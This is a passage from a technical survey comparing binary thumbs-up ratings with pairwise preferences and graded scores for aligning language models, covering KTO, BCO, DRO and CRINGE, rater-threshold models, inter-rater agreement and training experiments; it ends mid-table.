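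Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people feel about outcomes they can see, but raters never see the probability ratios that KTO uses. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly don't judge text with the value function they use for monetary gambles. Their family of "human-aware" losses, which they show also includes DPO, allows any value function that never decreases, so membership is little evidence that a loss reflects human psychology. The ablations support a curve that flattens at both ends, but someone could have proposed that curve without prospect theory.

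### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar loss without any psychology. Their method, BCO, treats the dialogue model as its own satisfaction classifier. It uses the score $s_\theta = \beta r_\theta$ to predict the rating and trains with the ordinary logistic loss:

$$-\log \sigma(s_\theta - \delta)\ \text{ for a good response}, \qquad -\log \sigma(\delta - s_\theta)\ \text{ for a bad one}$$

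The shift $\delta$ plays the part of the reference point.

They justify this by a link to DPO. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}} \;<\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+b)}} = \sigma(a+b)$$

Let $a$ be the good response's score minus $\delta$, and $b$ be $\delta$ minus the bad response's score. Since $\sigma(a)\sigma(b) < \sigma(a+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, taking negative logarithms shows that the two losses always sum to more than the DPO loss for that pair. Minimizing their sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though each loss needs only one response.

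The ceiling is useful only if it is close to the DPO loss. The extra terms $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$ are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two scores. If the good response scores 5 and the bad one 3, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the two classifier losses total 3.06 with $\delta = 0$ and 0.63 with $\delta = 4$. Since the data contain no pairs, BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average score of all good responses and that of all bad ones, and updates it during training.

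BCO's updates differ most from KTO's when the model gets an example badly wrong. The table shows the factor that multiplies the gradient for a good response, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1.

| Implied reward relative to the reference point | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.00025 | 0.0998 |
| −20 | 0.0105 | 0.0881 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0119 |
| 60 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

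At −60, BCO's gradient is 400 times as large as KTO's. This helps the model learn from a difficult example if the rating is right, but it also makes the model learn the mistake if the rating is wrong.

Jung and colleagues also object that KTO's reference point can't fall below zero. The average implied reward over the *reference* model's responses is never positive and has to fall as the trained model changes, so a floor of zero would keep the trained model too close to its starting point. However, KTO defines its reference point as an average over the *current* model's responses, which is never negative. The disagreement is about which model's responses should set the reference point when the ratings are of an older model's responses.

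Apart from the reference point, BCO's loss is the concave version that did poorly in the KTO ablations, yet Jung and colleagues found it did better than KTO. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness scores, counting a score of 4 as good and anything lower as bad. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO's responses beat the dataset's own more often than KTO's did for all four models. But they used the same settings for every method, apart from the number of training passes, although KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO. KTO might have done better with its own settings, so the comparison doesn't settle which loss shape is best.

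An earlier version of the BCO paper addresses another problem with unpaired ratings. The link to DPO assumes that good and bad responses come from similar contexts, but users may give most of their thumbs down to answers to factual questions, for example. Jung and colleagues estimated from the context alone how likely a good rating was, and gave more weight to bad responses in contexts where good ones were common. With a 1.6-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 13.8% to 16.2%.

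### A separate baseline for each context

KTO and BCO compare all the responses in a batch with the same reference point, although a thumbs up means less for an easy question than for a hard one. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, instead train a second network to estimate a baseline $V(x)$ for each context. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), starts from the exact solution of the RLHF goal, as DPO does. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO, doesn't cancel with a single response, so DRO learns it as $V(x)$. For a rating $h$ of 1 or 0, the loss is

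$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(h - V(x) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and half of the reference model's responses to a question are good. The correct baseline is $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is lowest when good responses are 1.46 times as likely as under the reference model and bad ones 0.54 times. If 95% of the reference model's responses are good, the baseline is 0.97, and the loss is lowest when good and bad responses are 1.03 and 0.38 times as likely. A thumbs up then barely changes a response's likelihood, while a thumbs down lowers it a lot.

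DRO's squared loss therefore gives the model a definite target, so if one update overshoots, the next corrects it. KTO has no such target and keeps moving the model in the same direction, by smaller and smaller amounts. But the squared loss has the most effect on examples furthest from their targets, so DRO lacks KTO's protection against wrong ratings. Its baseline network also has to generalise from similar contexts, because most contexts have only one rating.

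Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using small T5 models and a language model as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. They tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO and used a default for DRO. But DRO trained on the full numerical scores, while KTO trained only on whether each score was above the batch average. Some of DRO's advantage may come from this extra information, which a thumbs up or down wouldn't provide.

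An ablation gives better evidence for separate baselines. In shorter training runs, DRO beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons when it used a separate value for each context, and in 72.1% when it used a single value per batch. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

### Later variants and use in dialogue

Several variants from 2025 and 2026 change the reference point or apply the loss to new kinds of data. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapt KTO to models that refine a whole response in parallel instead of writing it token by token. Calculating the exact probability of a response in such a model takes too much computation, so they estimate a lower bound instead. They also drop the mismatched pairs and use the average implied reward of the batch's real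 examples as the reference point. This adds no computation, but the average can shift with the number of good responses in the batch. With a language model as the judge, the trained model beat the original in 62% to 66% of comparisons.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a BCO-style loss to imitate one person's writing without collecting any ratings. It treats that person's past texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. Most of what other people write is good, so the method reduces the penalty on their texts by an estimate of what everyone's writing has in common. Because other people's texts greatly outnumber the target person's, the method keeps a separate running average of the scores for each group and sets the reference point halfway between the two averages. Ma and colleagues report that it outperformed KTO and BCO.

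KTO gives one label to a whole response, so it penalises the harmless parts of a bad one too. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for computer programs by testing each function separately. It adds a KTO loss for each function to the loss for the whole program, extending Step-KTO, an earlier method for labelling the steps of mathematical solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 11.5% more problems than with plain KTO on one difficult benchmark and 7.7% more on another, although the original model had solved only about 5% of either. When a language model labelled the functions in place of the tests, it marked too many as faulty and the results got worse. Most dialogue has no equivalent test for individual sentences.

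In dialogue, the label can record whether a user approved of the response, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with KTO, or whether the response has a particular quality, such as empathy. In *WundtGPT*, Ren, He and colleagues (2024) trained a Chinese-language counselling model with SFT and then with KTO on responses labelled empathetic or not. Four psychologists and 30 other people rated it above the other models in six simulated consultations, but that comparison can't separate KTO's contribution from SFT's. The choice of $\beta$ may have changed the model's manner. In a sample conversation with a student who couldn't finish a paper, the version with $\beta = 0.1$ offered reassurance and told the student "The world and I love you". The version with $\beta = 0.001$ asked about concentration, sleep and eating, which is closer to the diagnostic questioning the researchers wanted.

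## What a binary rating tells compared with a score or a choice

KTO treats every thumbs up alike, but people differ in how good a response must be before they approve of it. In a simple model, each response has a hidden quality $q$ and each rater has a threshold $t$. The rater clicks thumbs up if $q > t$, and picks the response with the higher $q$ when choosing between two.

Suppose two responses to the same question have qualities of 1 and 2. A lenient rater with a threshold of 0 likes both, a rater with a threshold of 1.5 likes only the better one, and a strict rater with a threshold of 3 dislikes both. In a pairwise comparison, all three choose the better response.

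Real raters are less predictable, so a more realistic version makes the rating partly random:

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma(q - t)$$

If a response of quality $q$ gets a thumbs up with probability $\sigma(q - t)$, where $t$ is the threshold, then a response exactly at the threshold gets a thumbs up half the time. This is the Rasch model, which educational researchers use to predict whether a student of ability $q$ will correctly answer a question of difficulty $t$. For pairwise choices, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater picks the second response over the first as $\sigma(q_2 - q_1)$, which doesn't contain the threshold.

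| Threshold | Likes the weaker response | Likes the better response | Chooses the better response | Ratings needed of each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 54 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 73% | 31 |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 73% | 54 |

The last column shows how many ratings it takes for the expected gap between the two responses to reach twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance. Ratings are most informative when the threshold lies between the qualities of the two responses. With pairwise choices, 15 comparisons are enough, whatever the threshold.

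### What pairs cancel and what they lose

The rater's threshold and the difficulty of the context don't affect a comparison because they apply equally to both responses. If a question is so hard that every response to it is worse by 1.5, the qualities become −0.5 and 0.5. The lenient rater now likes only the better response, but the difference in quality is still 1. With unpaired ratings, a developer can't tell whether a response got a thumbs down because it was poor, the question was hard or the rater was strict. A separate baseline for each context, as in DRO, can correct for hard questions but not for strict raters.

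A choice between two responses doesn't show whether either one is good. When a rater compares two responses that both deserve a thumbs down, DPO still raises the better one's score relative to the other. If the rater instead gave each a thumbs down, KTO would make both less likely. The difference matters most when a model's responses are all bad in the same way, for example when every candidate contains the same false medical claim.

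Rater strictness can also affect even comparisons if the interface allows ties. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot responses and chose one or "neutral". Those who often chose "neutral" for helpfulness also tended to choose it for harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. Annotators seem to have personal thresholds for how large a difference must be to count.

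Choices between responses don't show how important an improvement is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one question and another that improves the style of its responses to two other questions. The model with better style wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth far more. They prove that no method using only such choices can always find the model a developer would prefer.

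Binary ratings would help here if people rejected the uncorrected medical response and accepted both versions of the others, because only the medical correction would then turn a thumbs down into a thumbs up. But if the style improvements also changed the rating this way, all three improvements would count equally. Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask how much money an improvement is worth, and they collected over 25,000 such judgements.

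### What graded scores add

A scale from 1 to 5 has four thresholds instead of one, so a single score locates a response's quality more precisely. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use an extension of the Rasch model for such scores. It gives the odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = q - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

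Here $\rho$ is the rater's strictness, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, such as fluency, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between the two scores. With only two scores, there is one $\tau$, and the formula reduces to the binary model with $t = \rho + \delta + \tau$.

A developer can also use this model to check whether raters use the scale as intended. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the estimated thresholds should increase along the scale. If moving from 3 to 4 appears easier than moving from 2 to 3, raters may not be treating 3 as a distinct level.

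Scores give more detail, but the same score can mean different things from different raters. For example, a rater with thresholds of −1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 gives a response of quality 1 a score of 3 and a response of quality 2 a score of 4. A stricter rater, whose thresholds are all 1 point higher, gives them 2 and 3. The first rater therefore gives a 3 to the weaker response, while the second gives it to the better one.

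Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found large differences of this kind among 15 experts who scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another did so in 81%, even though all of them had seen reference paintings for the score levels.

A developer can partly correct for differences in how raters use the scale by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This requires many scores from each person, which paid workers can supply but most chatbot users don't. It also works properly only if raters received responses of similar quality. If one user asks harder questions than another and gets worse responses, the correction removes that real difference in quality along with any difference in strictness.

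Raters can also disagree about which responses are better. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored the output of eight systems, and their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. They also ranked the systems differently. Once the analysis accounted for this, the differences between systems were no larger than expected from the choice of raters.

Cong and colleagues' results also suggest that strictness explains only part of the variation. They fitted their model to eight people's scores for 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. Although the model accounted for strictness and criterion, its expected scores typically differed from the real ones by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale. Some of this error arises because the model gives each summary a single quality value, although a summary can be fluent and still omit the main point.

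### Why DialogRPT turns votes into pairs

Votes on social media resemble graded scores without an upper limit, and context affects them even more. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes DialogRPT, a set of models trained on Reddit discussions to rank responses by the reaction they are likely to get. For each comment, the researchers recorded the number of direct replies, the length of the longest conversation that followed, and the upvotes minus the downvotes.

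They decided against predicting these numbers directly. A few discussions receive most of the votes, so a dull comment in a popular forum can outscore an interesting one in a quiet forum. Early comments also get more votes because more people see them. A model trained on raw counts could learn to recognise popular topics instead of good responses.

Gao and colleagues therefore built pairs according to these rules:

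1. Both comments reply to the same context, which cancels the popularity of the forum and the discussion.
2. People posted them within an hour of each other, which reduces the advantage of being early.
3. The winner's count exceeds the loser's by a minimum amount, both in absolute terms and in rank, so that a single stray vote doesn't decide the result.
4. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes can lose but never win.

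The model was trained on 133 million pairs of comments with the Bradley-Terry loss. The one-hour rule is necessary because two comments in the same discussion can be posted at different times, and pairing them doesn't remove the effect of timing. The rule on downvotes preserves a little information about how well a comment was received in absolute terms, since it prevents the less disliked of two unpopular comments from becoming a positive example.

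DialogRPT converts its output into a score between 0 and 1. A response that scores 0.7 should get a better reaction than one that scores 0.5 in the same conversation, but both could be poor. Because the model learned only from pairs, the score isn't the probability that someone would like the response. It also depends on which reaction the developer counts, such as upvotes or replies. The numbers of upvotes and replies correlated only weakly (0.35), perhaps because people who agree with a comment often just upvote it.

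### Theory of learning from biased raters

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares ratings and preferences mathematically, for a fixed list of contexts and possible responses with feedback collected in advance. Each response has a true reward $r$, and a rater gives it a noisy numerical score whose average is $\bar h(r)$. The function $\bar h$ can distort the scale but never reverses the order of two responses. In the paper's main example, $\bar h(r) = r^2$, so responses worth 0.5 and 1 get average scores of 0.25 and 1.

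The learning method for ratings averages each response's scores, subtracts a penalty from responses with few scores, and picks the response with the highest result. The method for preferences uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit rewards to people's choices, and similarly lowers its estimates for responses with little data. Ji and colleagues measure the shortfall, which is how much less reward the responses picked by a method earn than the best ones.

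Their first results favour preferences over ratings. If the data cover the best responses but only some of the others, the ratings method can keep a constant shortfall however much data it gets, because rare extreme scores distort its results. If the data cover all responses equally, the shortfall in the $r^2$ example can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, so halving it can take 16 times as many ratings. With preferences that follow the true rewards, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes 4 times as many comparisons.

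Learning is slow because the distortion, $r^2$, is almost flat near zero, so poor responses of different quality get nearly the same score. Thumbs ratings have a similar weakness when both responses are far from the rater's threshold. For example, a strict rater who almost never clicks thumbs up reveals little about which of two mediocre responses is better.

However, this comparison assumes that raters distort their scores but not their choices. Ji and colleagues then apply the same distortion to both, in a case with one context and two responses whose average scores lie between 0 and 1. They prove that

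$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{preferences}}} < \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ measures the noise in the scores. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever this is 4 or less, which is a lot of noise for scores in that range. The choices in this case are also very noisy. When the distorted rewards differ by at most 1, the Bradley-Terry formula has people pick the better response at most 73% of the time.

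Ji and colleagues infer that preferences work well in practice because people's choices are less biased than their scores. That is plausible, but they assume the amount of bias in their proofs rather than measure it. The guarantee for preferences also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of context-response combinations. With 100 combinations and rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee means little without an enormous dataset.

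The theory leaves out much of what makes thumbs ratings difficult. Ji and colleagues assume that all raters share the same distortion, so none is stricter than another. In their theory, each response needs its own feedback, whereas a language model generalises from similar responses. They also assume that the noise in scores is symmetric, which it generally isn't for a thumbs up or down. They don't consider that users choose which responses to rate.

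### How often raters agree

If people disagreed mainly because some rate more strictly than others, they should agree more on choices than on scores. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with 800 machine translations from German to English. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose between two translations or stated no preference. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

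| | Scores from 1 to 5 | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After correcting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | no equivalent |
| After also removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement of raters with their own earlier judgements | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters agreed about equally on scores and choices until Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for how strict each rater was. The lead for scores in the third row is weak evidence because it is based on 8 of the 16 raters who gave scores and 5 of the 14 who made choices, and the two groups were selected with different cutoffs. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. The students found choosing slightly easier, but had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad.

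Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on the two kinds of feedback and compared the models' predictions with the number of edits each translation needed. The correlation was stronger for scores (0.22) than for choices (0.13), and scores also led to a slightly better translation system. Human inconsistency probably doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers replaced the students with a perfectly consistent formula, the correlation was still higher for scores (0.26) than for choices (0.13). With so little data, 800 separate scores may have been easier to learn from than 400 pairs.

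In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether people's scores and choices contradict each other. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of those responses, then worked out which response in each pair had the higher score. The scores and choices matched in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons.

Most of the mismatches between scores and choices involved a tie. In 45% of comparisons, the two responses tied under one kind of feedback but not the other. In another 14%, scores and choices favoured different responses. Ties were common with scores because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, which left only three levels to separate them. In one contradiction, people who compared the responses liked one for its density and found the other dull, while people who scored them marked the dense one down for not following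 the instructions.

The mismatch between scores and choices may owe more to ordinary disagreement between people than to the form of the question. In Bansal and colleagues' data, choices matched scores about as well as they matched other people's choices. When they compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to their figures for scores against choices gives 63.1%.

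Zhao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having the same five experts score and compare each painting. On identical pairs, all five agreed 42% of the time when they chose directly, but only 29% of the time when the choices were inferred from their scores. The experts always scored the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them. The researchers' two methods for converting choices into scores, though, differed by an average of 0.28 points without any scores to fix the scale, and by 0.16 points with some.

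Side-by-side presentation may help mainly by drawing attention to details. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 when they marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they only chose the better one, so choosing without marking errors brought almost no improvement. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when language models are the judges, comparison can also exaggerate differences that don't matter, such as tone.

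Even a person's own choices are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. A developer who records only the winner can't tell which preferences were strong and which were slight.

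Good data can have low agreement between raters. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that strict and lenient raters should give different labels to the same text, and that what matters is each rater's consistency. A 60% approval rate in thumbs ratings can therefore come from six lenient raters and four strict ones who all judged the response carefully.

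Answers to more specific binary questions may be easier to predict than choices between responses. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people yes-or-no questions about how a chatbot had behaved in their conversations and how they had wanted it to behave. Language models predicted 77% to 83% of the answers about what people wanted, but at most 65% of their choices between responses. Some of this gap may come from questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting choices and the worst at predicting what people had wanted, so the two tasks seem to require different abilities.

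### What a judgement costs

The measured differences in time between choosing and scoring are small and depend on the material, although researchers often assume that choosing is quicker. Zhao and colleagues' experts typically took 12 to 46 seconds to score a painting on five criteria and 21 to 28 seconds to compare two paintings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to score an image caption and slightly less to compare captions, although comparing gave them twice as much to read. Participants in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), who judged videos of computer-generated gestures, finished each page about 6 seconds faster when comparing than when scoring.

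Reading takes up more of the annotation time when responses are long. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* needed seven minutes to choose between two long responses. Once someone has read both responses, making a more detailed judgement adds little time. Whitfill and Slocum's workers estimated that stating a price for an improvement took 6% to 10% longer than choosing between responses.

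Total rating time can depend more on the number of judgements than on how long each one takes. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours on scores and 108 hours on comparisons, because each expert compared 612 pairs, half of all possible pairs, to rank 50 paintings. A chatbot developer doesn't need a complete ranking and can collect one pair of responses per context, but still has to generate the second response.

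None of these studies timed a simple thumbs up or down. Paid workers would spend most of their time reading. In the earlier example, a developer needs about 62 ratings to learn which response is better, even with a well-placed threshold. Only 15 comparisons are needed, so workers would read 30 responses instead of about 62. Chatbot users, however, read the response anyway, so rating it takes only a click, while a comparison would require them to read a second response they hadn't asked for.

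## Training experiments that compare binary ratings with pairs and scores

In the threshold model, it takes far fewer comparisons than ratings to tell which of two responses is better. That doesn't guarantee that pairs train a better dialogue model, and two papers that tested this seem to contradict each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO, which uses only good-or-bad labels, matched or beat DPO on the same data. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* that a pairwise version of CRINGE clearly beat the binary one.

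### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. They gave DPO pairs of responses and gave KTO the same responses one at a time, with winners labelled good and losers bad. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the examples that SFT would have used.

After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Some of KTO's lead reflects a weakness of DPO rather than of paired ratings. Models trained with DPO without SFT gave much longer responses and often invented further turns of the conversation.

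The researchers also tried an even simpler use of binary labels. They gave every winning response a reward of +1 and every losing response −1, and trained with a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This matched DPO on every model except the largest.

The biggest differences came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. The tests are the ones from the KTO ablations.

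| Training | Mathematics | Reasoning | Languages | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per context | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

If the mathematics test had 200 questions, KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO would be 27 questions, more than chance would usually produce. KTO kept most of this lead when it used only one response from each pair, which halved the data.

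The last row is the concave version from those ablations. Although it was trained on binary labels, it scores within 2.5 points of DPO on every test. So the shape of the loss seems to explain KTO's advantage here, and the form of the data makes little difference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded up to 90% of the good examples when training Llama-7B, which left most of the bad examples unpaired. With a weight of 13.33 on each remaining good example, KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs.

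### Binary against pairwise CRINGE

Binary CRINGE applies SFT to good responses and penalises each token of a bad one relative to a likely alternative. The pairwise version multiplies this loss by a gate that depends on the margin, which is how much more probable the winner is than the loser:

$$M = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)$$

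$b$ and $\tau$ determine where the gate closes and how gradually. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, the gate is 0.50 at a margin of −10, 0.27 at zero and 0.05 at 20. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model still favours the loser. Because the gate depends on the model's own probabilities, minimising the loss also raises the margin directly, much as DPO does.

Xu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone SFT and trained it on 10,000 human choices from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from feedback. For a second round, the trained model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. The table shows how often a language model preferred the resulting models' responses to those of OpenAI's older Davinci-003.

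| Training | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, all-or-nothing gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The paper's main table compares pairwise CRINGE after two rounds (54.7%) with DPO after one (50.2%). With equal numbers of rounds, pairwise CRINGE beats DPO by only one or two points, but it beats binary CRINGE by six or seven.

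SFT alone reached 36.7%, so in the first round binary labels gave about three fifths of the improvement that pairs gave. Much of the remaining gap depends on how the loss uses the pairs. With a gate that switches each pair on or off, training on pairs beat binary CRINGE by only 1.9 points.

Xu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a fault that a program can detect. They trained GPT-2 to stop repeating three-word sequences, which it did about 15 times per response. One round of binary CRINGE cut this to 1.2, and one round of pairwise CRINGE cut it to 1.4. Binary labels were therefore enough to remove most of the repetition, but the pairwise loss did better on word overlap with human text, which rose from 11.7 to 12.4 on a scale of 100. With the binary loss, overlap fell slightly to 11.3.

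### Why both results can be right

Both papers include comparisons with DPO. KTO matched or beat DPO, binary CRINGE did worse than DPO, and pairwise CRINGE did slightly better. These results are compatible, since neither paper compares KTO with pairwise CRINGE. The two binary losses, KTO and binary CRINGE, also have little in common, and only KTO uses a reference model.

The experiments also used different tasks and models. KTO's largest lead was in mathematics, with a model built on Mistral-7B. AlpacaFarm tests how well models follow general instructions, and Xu and colleagues used an older Llama model. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran their main comparisons at DPO's usual learning rate. KTO usually needs a higher rate, so it might have done even better with one.

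The CRINGE comparison is a better test of the data format than the comparison of KTO with DPO, because most of the loss function stays the same. KTO and DPO differ in both loss function and data format, so comparing them shows that a developer can use binary ratings instead of pairs without losing quality, but not that the ratings contain as much information as pairs.

### What splitting pairs leaves out

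Both papers made their binary labels mainly by splitting pairs. Such labels are easier to learn from than users' real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each context gets one good and one bad response, so bad labels aren't concentrated on hard questions. The numbers of good and bad examples are equal, and users don't choose which responses get rated. In the threshold model, splitting also always puts the threshold between the two responses, where a rating is most informative.

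Splitting pairs also means that when a person prefers one excellent response to another, the loser counts as bad, although a user would probably have given it a thumbs up. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conversion naive and expect a better one to improve the results. These experiments test whether a loss needs information about which responses were paired, not whether clicks from users can replace careful comparisons.

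The KTO paper comes closer to real ratings with OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations with several responses to the same context. Keeping one response per context removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the responses of a Mistral-7B model trained with KTO on the remaining data to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO with all the data. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The one-response version therefore did at least about as well as DPO, but its lead could be due to chance.

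Human judges saw a bigger difference. They preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%. The difference is significant, but this version of KTO was trained on all the data. Even the one-response labels came from people comparing two responses, one of which was discarded before training.

### Contradictory raters

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO does well on public datasets partly because the people who labelled them disagree. They prove a theorem about a context with only two possible responses, $a$ and $b$, where a majority share $p$ of people prefers $a$. The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing $a$ equals $p$, which gives

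$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model gives $a$ a probability of 20% and $b$ 80%. DPO raises the ratio of $a$'s probability to $b$'s from 0.25 to 0.375, so its best model produces $a$ only 27% of the time. The model still usually produces $b$, even though DPO has learned that most people prefer $a$.

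After splitting, $a$ has a good label 60% of the time and a bad label 40%. Opposite labels on the same response push its probability in opposite directions with equal strength, so KTO raises the probability of $a$ and, by the same reasoning, lowers that of $b$. KTO has no target ratio at which to stop, so it keeps shifting probability towards $a$.

The result in this example depends on $\beta$. At the usual value of 0.1, the factor in front of the reference ratio is 58 instead of 1.5, and DPO's best model would produce $a$ 94% of the time. DPO would then favour the minority's choice only if the reference model made $b$ more than 58 times as likely as $a$. That can easily happen with long responses. If both have 100 tokens, $b$'s tokens need to be only 4% more likely on average.

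The theorem also requires equal weights on good and bad examples. KTO's recommended range allows a weight of up to 1.5 on good examples. At that weight, if 55% of people prefer $a$, training starts by making $a$ less likely whenever the reference model gives it a probability above 75%. The theorem also compares the direction of a single KTO step with the model that DPO would end up with, rather than comparing two trained models.

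Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not contradict each other in this way. If 90% of users like $a$ and 80% like $b$, KTO raises the probability of both, and the theorem doesn't apply. Siding with the majority isn't always desirable either. If 60% of users prefer $a$ and the other 40% have different needs, a model that nearly always produces $a$ serves that 40% badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

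"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" concludes that DPO should work better when preferences are consistent and KTO when they are noisy. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it by varying the amount of disagreement.

### Scores and preferences on the same responses

A fair comparison of scores with preferences requires both for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They asked three to five annotators per task to score two responses on five-point scales and then say which was better and by how much. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not rate them as equally good. The researchers then removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no clear preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

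The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. This agreement is much stronger than Bansal and colleagues found between scores and choices, probably because the same people gave both in one sitting. But when two responses had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Thumbs ratings would probably hide even more of these preferences, because more responses tie when there are only two levels.

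Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model picks the better of two responses.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
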